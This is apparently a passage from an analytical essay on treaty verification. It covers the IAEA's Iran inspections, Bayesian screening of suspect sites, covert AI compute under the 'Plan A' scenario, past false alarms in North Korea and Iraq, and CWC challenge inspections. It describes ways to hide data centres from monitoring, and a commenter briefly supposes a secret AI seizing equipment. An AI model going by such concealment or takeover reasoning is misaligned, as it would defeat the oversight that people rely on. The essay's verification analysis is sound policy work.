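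The IAEA does not name its informants, and it says its questions about these sites came from its own evaluations. Most outside accounts trace the leads for Varamin and Marivan to the stolen records. Both could be true, because the agency could have compared the Israeli documents with satellite images and its own files before asking Iran about the sites.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to The Star's *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Summaries disagree on which three locations these were. An archive's description of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) names Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Truth International, citing David Albright, head of the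 Institute for Science and International Security, replaces Turquzabad with Marivan. Albright's list fits the dates better, since Turquzabad was a storage site from 2009 to 2018. Nobody outside Iran seems to know where the equipment went afterwards.

### Computing leaves no such residue

Inspectors found evidence at Varamin sixteen years after the site was demolished, but a demolished data centre would leave nothing comparable. A chip used for a year of prohibited training is practically indistinguishable from one used for weather forecasting. The evidence is in the stored data, which an owner can erase or move abroad before inspectors arrive.

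Robots leave physical traces of use, such as worn gears, oil and metal dust, but the wear is much the same whether software or a person decided when to start them. Controllers may also keep error logs and count operating hours, which an inspector could compare with staff records. But an owner can remove those records by replacing the controller, far more easily than Iran could have removed every particle from Kalaye.

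A treaty could require machines to keep records that their owners cannot alter unnoticed. However, this would help only with machines that had the recording system from the start, and an owner who built a secret site would leave the system out or disable it.

### Iran's objections

Iran objects both to the IAEA's questions and to the sources of its information. In 2025 its foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation said that the May report relied on fabricated Israeli information and dealt with minor matters outside the agency's mandate, according to IRNA's *Tehran* (2025). In 2020 Iran had similarly argued that allegations from intelligence services did not oblige it to open a site. It regards the sites as matters of the past, and its atomic energy organisation took the May report as confirmation that there was no credible evidence of a military programme, according to Press TV's *Iran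 says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature* (2025).

The IAEA's Board has accepted since the early 1990s that the agency may use information from member states. Israel has an interest in making Iran look guilty, so its claims need independent checks. Swipe samples provided one. Inspectors followed up the later leads with samples at three sites and found processed uranium at all of them. Iran has suggested that saboteurs might have planted it. That would explain the particles, but not why Iran emptied one site and demolished another before inspectors arrived.

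Iran also tried to learn what the IAEA knew. The agency complained that Iran had obtained one of its confidential safeguards reports but did not explain how (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). If a facility's owner knows which building inspectors suspect, the owner can clean it before they arrive.

Iran's fear that inspections will help its enemies choose targets is harder to dismiss. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 27 February 2026, the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and the next war began the following day. The timing does not show that the reports caused the attacks, and the United States had already massed forces in the region, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). But a state that expects an attack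 has a reason to keep inspectors away even if it is hiding nothing forbidden.

Iran Daily, a state newspaper, carried a legal version of this objection. It cited the 1970 negotiations to argue that the drafters of the safeguards rules did not provide for wartime access, and it warned that inspectors' findings would reach the Board's members, which include the United States. However, Iran's agreement requires a special report on the state of its nuclear material after events such as an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran has not provided one.

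### The loss of access since June 2025

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. Israel and the United States then bombed several of the sites over twelve days, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

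The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits that shows where nuclear material is. To restore it, inspectors would have to find the material and measure it again, as switching the cameras back on would not be enough. They last estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

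After an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025, inspectors returned that autumn to the Bushehr power station, a research reactor in Tehran and other undamaged sites. The bombed sites stayed closed to them, and the war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged more facilities. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim accord that mentioned IAEA supervision. Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen", but Iran's foreign ministry denied that inspectors would visit the bombed sites (ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026)).

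By November inspectors were visiting only Bushehr, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran had earlier discussed practical matters such as contamination at the damaged sites, but now refused access until there was a wider political settlement. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agency must also condemn the attacks first, according to JNS's *Iran*.

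Of Iran's plants, the IAEA is most worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran itself declared to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026), but the agency could not confirm this.

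Diplomats think the enrichment plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. The IAEA said in its November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). If a declaration gives only the city, the plant is nearly as hard for inspectors to verify as if it had not been declared.

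None of this shows that Iran is making a weapon. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of attempts to repair the damaged nuclear facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. However, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The last step would need only a small plant, and even a large centrifuge hall is hard to detect from its power use. Satellite images could show that Natanz was still in ruins, but they couldn't rule out a few hundred centrifuges somewhere else.

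### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has been digging tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres south of Natanz, since 2020. It announced the project as a centrifuge assembly plant to replace one that had burned down. According to Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*, analysts estimate that parts of the complex lie 80 to 100 metres below the surface, and inspectors have never been inside.

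Private analysts have given this site more attention than most suspect sites. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, reported more building work in 2026 than in any earlier year. His team at CSIS, a think tank, used six years of images, the latest from 9 August. The images showed excavation giving way to what was probably construction inside the mountain. Outside, Iran had reinforced the entrances, paved roads, built a security perimeter and flattened heaps of excavated rock. Analysts can use such heaps to estimate how much space there is underground, so flattening them makes that estimate harder.

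The CSIS team could not tell from the images what the tunnels were for, but gave three possible uses: the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran had announced, an enrichment plant, or a site for other weapons-related work, such as making uranium metal. It could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges there in the autumn of 2025, according to NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). A few lorries could have delivered the centrifuges between two images, and any lorries that did appear in an image might have been carrying ordinary building supplies.

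Gulf News' *New satellite images show Iran expanding fortified underground site near Natanz* (2026) reports that CSIS saw none of the activity it would expect from an enrichment plant and judged that the site was not operating as one. Albright had reached the same view in July, in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The absence of such activity is reasonable evidence against a large plant with regular deliveries and many staff, but much weaker evidence against a few hundred centrifuges.

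Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images were not enough to determine what was happening there and called for IAEA inspectors. He was right about the images, but CSIS noted that Iran was keeping out the inspectors who could have answered the question. Eslami says that Iran builds underground to protect its sites from attack, not to hide them. A deep tunnel both protects and hides a site, so its depth is poor evidence of either motive.

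A newer tunnel site shows that open-source analysts can find construction quickly but may learn little about its purpose. In November 2026, less than a year after visible work began in December 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security identified a large complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. By then it had at least four active tunnel entrances and several checkpoints. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that the institute said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose, but another analyst thought the entrances looked like those of Iran's missile bases. A missile base would not violate Iran's safeguards agreement, and the IAEA would have no reason to inspect it.

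### Failure to detect and failure to get in

Until 2025, detection was usually the main problem in Iran. Varamin stayed hidden from inspectors for about twenty years, but they took samples there within roughly a year of the IAEA asking about it. Since June 2025, most of the known problems have been about access. The next table shows how much outsiders know about four of them.

| Site or material | Does it exist? | Where is it? | Has the IAEA inspected it? |
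|---|---|---|---|
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran says so | Unconfirmed, perhaps in the Isfahan tunnels | Never |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Yes, 440.9 kg before the June 2025 attacks | The IAEA believes more than 200 kg is at one site | Not since June 2025 |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Yes | Known | Never |
| Behjatabad tunnels | Yes | Known | No, and the purpose is unclear |

Better satellites or more informants might locate the Isfahan plant and the rest of the uranium. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Grossi, when asked about the reward, said the most credible information came from inspectors using their legal powers. An informant could describe what is inside Pickaxe Mountain, but inspectors would still have to enter the site to verify the account.

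On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the breach behind the referral was Iran's failure to explain the uranium at the old undeclared sites, and the dispute over the bombed sites came later. The referral came seven years after the first samples at Turquzabad. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto any action by the Council.

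## Combining weak evidence and choosing where to inspect

The tunnels at Behjatabad could belong to a nuclear site or to a missile base. Most clues about undeclared sites are similarly ambiguous, consistent with either a violation or something harmless. A treaty body can inspect only a few of the places that look odd, so it has to work out how strong the evidence is when several weak clues are combined, and which places to visit.

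### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged site is a real violation. In words, it divides the number of real violations that a method flags by the number of all sites it flags. In symbols, with V for a violation and F for a flag:

P(V | F) = P(F | V) × P(V) ÷ [P(F | V) × P(V) + P(F | not V) × P(not V)]

P(V | F) means the probability of V given F. P(V) is the base rate, the share of all candidate sites that are violations. P(F | V) is the share of violations that the method detects, and P(F | not V) is its false alarm rate.

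Take an invented example. A country has 20,000 candidate buildings, and five of them contain undeclared data centres. Software that searches satellite images catches 90% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it flags 4.5 real sites and 200 innocent ones, so the probability that a flagged building is a violation is:

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2.2%

Analysts then check the flagged buildings against electricity records. This check catches 80% of real sites and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones, and its errors are independent of the software's. About 3.6 real sites and 10 innocent ones remain, so roughly one in four is real. The share is this low, even though both methods seem accurate, because innocent buildings outnumbered violations by about 4,000 to one before screening.

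The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a violation by its likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

odds afterwards = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) × (0.8 ÷ 0.05) = (1 ÷ 4,000) × 90 × 16 = 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to one correspond to a probability of about 26%. To raise that to 90%, analysts would need another independent clue that is 25 times as likely at a violating site as at an innocent one.

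Requiring both flags also misses an average of 1.4 of the five real sites. If analysts instead kept every building that either method flagged, they would catch 98% of the violations, but their list would also include about 1,190 buildings with no violation.

The rates in this example are invented because nobody appears to have published real ones.

### Errors that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the methods' errors are independent, and for these two methods they probably aren't. A frozen-food warehouse has large cooling units on its roof and draws power day and night, so it could cause a false alarm in both. The next table shows how the results of the invented example change if some of the software's false alarms recur in the electricity records.

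| Share of the software's false alarms that the records repeat | Innocent sites left | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 10 | 26% |
| 20% | 40 | 8% |
| 50% | 100 | 3% |

At 50%, the electricity records add almost nothing to what the images showed. An analyst who still multiplied by 16 would put the chance at 26% when it was really 3%.

The two methods can also miss the same sites. An owner who puts a data centre underground and runs it on a private generator hides it from both. If the electricity records also missed every site that the software missed, keeping every building that either method flagged would catch 90% of the violations instead of 98%.

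A new clue is more useful if it could be wrong for different reasons than the existing evidence. An electrician's account of wiring the building, for example, does not depend on what the roof looks like. But if the electrician came forward because a newspaper had printed the satellite image, the account and the image are no longer independent.

### Detection over several years

A site that escapes notice this year may not escape next year. If the chance of detection is 20% a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance over five years is:

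1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If a hidden site has a 20% chance of being detected each year, the chance of detecting it within ten years is 89%, but only if each year's chance is independent of the others. Suppose instead that half of all hidden sites have a 40% chance of detection each year and the other half can never be found. The average chance in the first year is still 20%, but the chance of detection within five years is only 46%, and it never exceeds 50%.

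The yearly figure is also a guess. Eight undeclared Iranian sites became known after a median of about eight years, and a constant chance of roughly 8% a year would produce that median. That rate gives a 35% chance of detection over five years, or less if other sites are still hidden.

How much this matters depends on how long the violator needs. With a 20% chance of detection each year, a two-year project would escape 64% of the time.

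### The number of candidates

The worldwide counts of data centres mentioned earlier, 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, come from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten describe the first range as a 70% confidence interval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a figure of about 500 for sites above 10 MW.

Pilz and Heim estimated that there were about 100 data centres above 100 MW. They added up the largest sites of American technology companies and assumed that China had half as many. As a check, they calculated an upper limit of 225 by assuming that such sites used at most half of the 45,000 MW that all data centres drew, and that each drew 100 MW on average.

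These estimates predate most of the AI building boom, so today's totals are almost certainly higher. No newer public count seems to cover the same sizes. The next table shows results for the two invented methods on candidate pools of different sizes, assuming five violations per pool and independent errors. The last row uses the number of "basic-level" smart factories in China.

| Candidates | Innocent sites that both methods flag | Chance that a flagged site is real |
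|---|---|---|
| 335 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 1,325 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 42% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 15 | 19% |
| 56,000 | 28 | 11% |

The top rows are too optimistic because the counts cover only buildings already known as data centres, and a violator would use one known as something else. The candidates for a 10 MW site also include every other building with a similar electrical load.

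The bottom rows are too optimistic because small sites are also harder to detect. If both detection rates fell by half, the methods together would catch, on average, only 0.9 of the five sites. With 30,000 candidates, about one in 18 flagged sites would then be real.

The pool also grows as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, computing that needs 10 MW today would need about 1 MW in five years. Koopmanschap and Barten can only put the number of data centres above 1 MW between 1,325 and 30,000. If a treaty kept the same computing limit, inspectors would therefore have to search among more buildings every year.

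### Which sites to inspect

A site does not have to be a probable violation to be worth inspecting. It depends on how a needless visit compares with a missed violation:

inspect if probability > cost of a needless visit ÷ (cost of a needless visit + cost of a missed violation)

If missing a violation is 50 times as bad as bothering an innocent owner, the threshold for inspecting a building is about a 2% chance of a violation. In the invented example, inspecting the 14 or so buildings that both methods flagged would find three or four of the five violations, which most inspectorates would consider an excellent result. The threshold for punishment is much higher. If wrongly attacking a country were as bad as missing a violation, the threshold for an attack would be 50%, and each flagged building has only about a 25% chance of being a violation.

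When more sites exceed the threshold than inspectors can visit, they should also consider how much computing each site could hide. A 5% chance of a 100 MW data centre deserves more attention than a 25% chance of a 10 MW one, because the expected hidden capacity is 5 MW rather than 2.5 MW. Inspectors should also consider how long the evidence will last, since a roof will soon cover half-built foundations, whereas a large substation will still be there next year.

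If an inspectorate always follows its ranking, an owner who learns that it looks for rows of fans and flat power loads will design a site with neither. Some inspections should therefore be chosen at random from the buildings that the software flagged. Twenty random visits a year among these 204 buildings would find a violation about every two years, while twenty among all 20,000 buildings would have a 0.5% chance each year of finding any of the five violations. The visits to flagged buildings would also show how often the software is wrong, which the inspectors need to know before they can use Bayes' rule.

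### The covert-project model in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied this kind of reasoning to a possible deal between the United States and China. It describes its scenario, *AI 2040* (which it also calls Plan A), as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments take control of all new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can monitor.

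Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the Plan A scenario, reports that the scenario's team thinks it could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to the rest.

The remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the group's own range. The group's model assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal. China then obtains 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) before the United States has unambiguous evidence. The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The model's median is about 1.5 million, but in the branch of the story that follows a covert project, the project has about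 500,000. None of these figures accounts for detection after the deal begins.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 exceeds the size of the covert project in the story. The smugglers faced weakly enforced export controls rather than a treaty with inspectors in every chip plant, but they also had no government programme to organise them.

In the scenario, the project is hidden under a hydroelectric dam, where it could take power before any meter records it. 500,000 H100 chips would draw about 650 MW. If chip efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 each year for six years, newer chips would need only about 39 MW to do the same work. Splitting them across four sites would bring each site to about 10 MW, which is around the size at which satellite searches become unreliable.

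Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. The authors are very confident that no covert project would remain by 2040 in their scenario, because they expect working lie detectors and better monitoring of AI by then. Nobody has yet shown that such lie detectors are possible. Even without this technology, the authors think somebody would very likely detect a project of this size, but they are less sure. A 20% yearly chance of detection would give an 89% chance over ten years, but the 8% yearly chance that fits the Iranian sites would give only 58%. The authors also say that they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

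Readers have criticised the model for opposite reasons. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter estimated a greater than 70% chance that spies would expose a covert project, and added that most AI chips fail after about five years. If chips do fail that quickly, a project without enough spares would run short of hardware long before the decade ended, though chip lifetimes vary with use.

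The same commenter would rather dismantle the chip industry than monitor it, arguing that in a world full of computing power and robots, a secret AI could seize equipment that others had built. One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling might make matters worse, because 100,000 hidden chips matter little when everyone has many more but could be decisive once nobody else has any. They disagree about how much harm a missed site would do, which affects the threshold for inspection as much as the odds of detection do.

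Another commenter expects researchers to publish a learning method efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware. If they do, locating 98.5% of the chips would help little, because a violator would need only a tiny part of the remaining 1.5%.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a problem that better detection would not solve. Under Plan A, each country could destroy much of the other's computing, yet the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before that happens. The critique points out that radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would come from experts who disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that handling disputes case by case would still be better than having no deal, and invited proposals for a more structured process. Governments could at least agree in advance how much evidence justifies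 a visit and how much more they would need for more severe action.

### Kumchang-ri

A false alarm in North Korea shows how expensive a single visit can be. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, in the mountains north-west of Yongbyon. Satellite images showed thousands of people digging. Some analysts believed North Korea was building a reactor or a plutonium separation plant there, in breach of its 1994 agreement with the United States.

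In November the American envoy Charles Kartman said there was compelling evidence that the site was nuclear, but his government soon softened the claim. Congress made funding for the 1994 agreement conditional on progress over the site. North Korea denied the accusation and demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in, and the United States announced a potato-growing project and large shipments of food aid, which American officials insisted were not payment for the visit.

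A team of American specialists visited Kumchang-ri in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable in size and layout for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon and poorly designed for separating plutonium, although North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. A second team found no significant change a year later.

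North Korea had nine months between the newspaper report and the visit, long enough to remove equipment. But it could not have changed the shape of the mountain's interior without being noticed, and that shape was the best evidence against a reactor.

The base rate explains much of the mistake. North Korea is thought to have thousands of underground sites, most of them military. If one in a thousand is nuclear, and the digging and location at Kumchang-ri were 50 times as likely at a nuclear site as at another tunnel, the probability that Kumchang-ri was nuclear would still be only about 5%. A 5% chance justifies asking for a visit, but not calling the evidence compelling.

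The empty tunnels were also weak evidence about the rest of the country. At about the same time, North Korea was obtaining centrifuge technology from the Khan network. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon itself.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The most damaging false alarms were about Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned after a four-year absence. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while a new UN body, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA, led UNMOVIC. By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before.

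Governments that were sure Iraq had hidden weapons gave the inspectors lists of places to search. Blix later said his teams went to roughly thirty of them. They found no banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons at any of these sites, and found something relevant at only a few, such as old documents on uranium enrichment in a scientist's home.

By Bayes' rule, how much those visits should have lowered confidence that Iraq had hidden weapons depends on how good the tips were. If Iraq had such weapons and each tip had a 20% chance of leading to some, the chance that thirty independent visits would all fail was 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Someone who had been 90% sure that the weapons existed should then have been about 1% sure. If each tip had only a 5% chance, thirty failures would happen 21% of the time, and 90% confidence should have fallen to about 66%. Supporters of war could reject the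 1% figure only by accepting that their information about locations was poor.

Several officials instead took the failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. If an empty site counts as evidence of concealment, no inspection can count as evidence that the weapons don't exist. Blix later asked how governments could be completely certain that the weapons existed but know nothing about where they were.

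The inspectors also examined specific claims that the United States and Britain had made in public.

| Claim | Evidence behind it | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges | Intercepted shipments; the tubes were strong and precisely made | Drawings and earlier orders matched a small artillery rocket |
| Iraq tried to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger | Letters and a contract, among other reports | The documents were forgeries |
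| Iraq made biological weapons in lorries | Defectors' accounts | No such lorries; one named site stored seed |
| Iraq moved banned munitions before an inspection | Two satellite images of a depot | The images were weeks apart, and the movement could have been routine |

The United States gave the Niger documents to the IAEA in February 2003, and the agency's staff exposed them as forgeries within hours, mostly by searching the internet. One letter from 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

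A forged document does not prove that the story in it is false. Britain said it had other evidence of Iraqi interest in uranium from Niger, and an official British review defended that judgement in 2004. But the story was implausible from the start, since Iraq already had about 500 tonnes of uranium concentrate at Tuwaitha, under the IAEA's seals. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team of more than a thousand people, found no sign that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

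The claim about lorries is the clearest case of overlapping errors. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile laboratories. If four independent sources each multiplied the odds of the claim by five, together they would multiply them by 625. But a presidential commission reported in 2005 that nearly all of the information came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. American intelligence had already identified another of the four as a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

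Analysts had an earlier chance to catch Curveball lying. He said lorries drove in and out of a building at Djerf al Nadaf, near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall across the route. Analysts supposed that Iraq might have put up the wall to mislead them. The commission also found that analysts had reported growing activity at suspected chemical sites partly because satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often.

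### Intelligence from interested states

A verifier has to consider intelligence even from states that want a particular answer. Israel had a strong interest in accusing Syria and Iran, and it was right about Dair Alzour and Turquzabad. In Bayes' terms, a motive matters because it makes an accusation more likely when the accused is innocent. If a hostile state would denounce 60% of real violations and 30% of harmless sites that looked suspicious, its accusation would only double the odds of a violation. Evidence that the verifier can check for itself may shift the odds far more, whoever supplied it.

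Selecting which evidence to present can mislead even when every piece is genuine. If one in a hundred harmless industrial sites has a feature that looks sinister, a government that examines 500 harmless sites will find about five with that feature. An inspectorate that saw only the pictures of those five would think it had strong evidence. It should therefore ask how many sites the analysts examined and what they would have expected an innocent site to look like.

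The inspectorate also needs the material behind the conclusion. For a satellite image, it needs the place and date so that it can buy its own image from a different company. A government will rarely name a human source, but it can say whether the source saw the site in person and whether other governments rely on the same source, since two agencies that both cite "a defector" may be citing the same person.

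Staff need to check that a document is authentic before anyone discusses what it means. Forgers write what their readers expect, so a document that fits the existing theory perfectly deserves as much suspicion as one that does not. Staff can compare names, dates, letterheads and reference numbers with genuine papers from the same office, as the IAEA did with the Niger letters. Those letters got a minister's name wrong, a mistake that a better forger would have avoided. The strongest test is to look for physical evidence that should exist if the document is genuine and that a forger could not have arranged, such as uranium particles in a particular warehouse.

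Inspectors should normally accept information from governments without giving any in return. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on the Iraqi government, which confirmed what Iraq had long alleged and destroyed much of the commission's remaining credibility. At UNMOVIC, Blix accepted tips from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for them, and he employed his inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. The drawback is that governments may share less if they get nothing back.

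A verifier can also record how often each state's tips uncover violations. If one state's tips do so one time in five and another's one time in a hundred, the verifier should give more weight to the first state's next accusation. This record would also discourage states from using accusations to get inspectors into a competitor's factory.

A forged memo about secret control software in a robot factory would be much harder to refute than a false claim about uranium. Inspectors could not test its claim with swipe samples, and the owner could explain an empty control room by saying the staff were on a break. The inspectors would have to arrive while the line was running and see who, if anyone, could stop it.

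## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The challenge inspection of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best-developed procedure for getting inspectors into a suspicious site at short notice. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A Director-General heads its permanent staff, the Secretariat, and 41 members sit on its Executive Council.

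FAS's *Article IX* reproduces the rules for requesting a challenge inspection, and FAS's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces Part X of the Verification Annex, the rules for conducting one.

### The request

Suppose one member suspects another of making nerve agent at an undeclared pesticide plant. It sends a request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request has to include:

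- the accused state and the airport or other point of entry that the inspectors will use;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected breach, the provisions it concerns, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion;
- the name of an observer from the requesting state.

The requesting state can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. If the request included the location and the accused state sat on the Council, it would learn the location as soon as the other members did.

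The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts preparing a team. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting nor the accused state may vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if any nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it.

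If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's council voted for it.

### From notice to entry

The table shows the latest time for each step at an undeclared site, with an example in which the accused state receives notice at 6 a.m. on a Monday.

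| Hours after the team lands | Example | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | Monday, 6 a.m. | The accused state has the request and the location |
| 0 | Monday, 6 p.m. | The team lands and presents its mandate |
| 12 | Tuesday, 6 a.m. | The state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
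| 36 | Wednesday, 6 a.m. | The team has reached the site |
| 108 | Saturday, 6 a.m. | The state has let the team inside |
| 192 | Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The inspection has ended, unless the state agrees to extend it |

Agreeing on the perimeter can cause the longest delay. The requesting state draws a line at least ten metres outside the buildings and fenced areas it wants inspectors to enter. The accused state may propose a different line, which must contain the whole requested area and should normally run close to the original. If the request covers one hall on an industrial estate, the accused state might propose the fence around the estate. The two sides can negotiate for up to 24 hours at the point of entry and another 72 hours at the site. If they still disagree, the accused state's line becomes final, but that state must admit the team to the originally requested area by the same deadline.

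The longest lawful delay between notice and entry is therefore:

12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days

This assumes the shortest permitted notice. If the Director-General gave 24 hours' notice, the total could reach 132 hours.

For most declared plants, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and be allowed inside after a briefing of no more than three hours. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, the total delay is at most 39 hours. An owner can have three times as long to prepare if the plant was never declared. The drafters probably allowed the extra time because an undeclared site might be a military base with unrelated secrets.

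Nobody has to record traffic during the first 24 hours after notice. For the next 24 hours, the accused state may record it using logs, photographs or video. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter, where they can film the exits and check lorries but may not search people or private cars. A requesting state with its own satellites could photograph the roads during the first day, but a satellite that passes every few hours would miss many vehicles.

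While the two sides negotiate, inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They can point instruments inwards, wipe surfaces, and sample air, soil and waste water, so they might detect traces of nerve agent before they enter.

### The inspection and the report

The inspectors have 84 hours inside the site. None of them may come from the requesting or accused state. The requesting state's observer can follow the work and make recommendations. The accused state may refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal.

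The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report follows within 30 days and goes to every member. It gives the inspectors' factual findings and assesses how much access they had, so a state that obstructs the team cannot easily present the result as proof of innocence.

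The Executive Council, not the inspectors, considers whether the inspected state broke the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the request was abusive. Article IX's only penalty for an abusive request is that the requesting state may have to pay some of the costs. If the Council finds a breach, it can recommend measures to the conference of all members, which can suspend a state's rights or refer a grave case to the United Nations.

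### Managed access

Managed access lets the accused state protect secrets while the inspectors answer the question raised in the request. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

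It can also offer random access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If one building contains a weapons workshop, their chance of choosing it is 25%. If three buildings contain workshops, the chance of choosing at least one is:

1 − (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 60%

In return, the state has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach. At the pesticide plant, the owner might cover a reaction vessel because its design is a trade secret. The inspectors could ask the owner to lift part of the cover so they can see where the pipes lead, or they could sample the waste from the vessel. If the state refuses full access to a room, it could let the inspectors look in from the doorway. The state may cite national security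 or constitutional limits on searches to restrict access, but not to conceal a breach.

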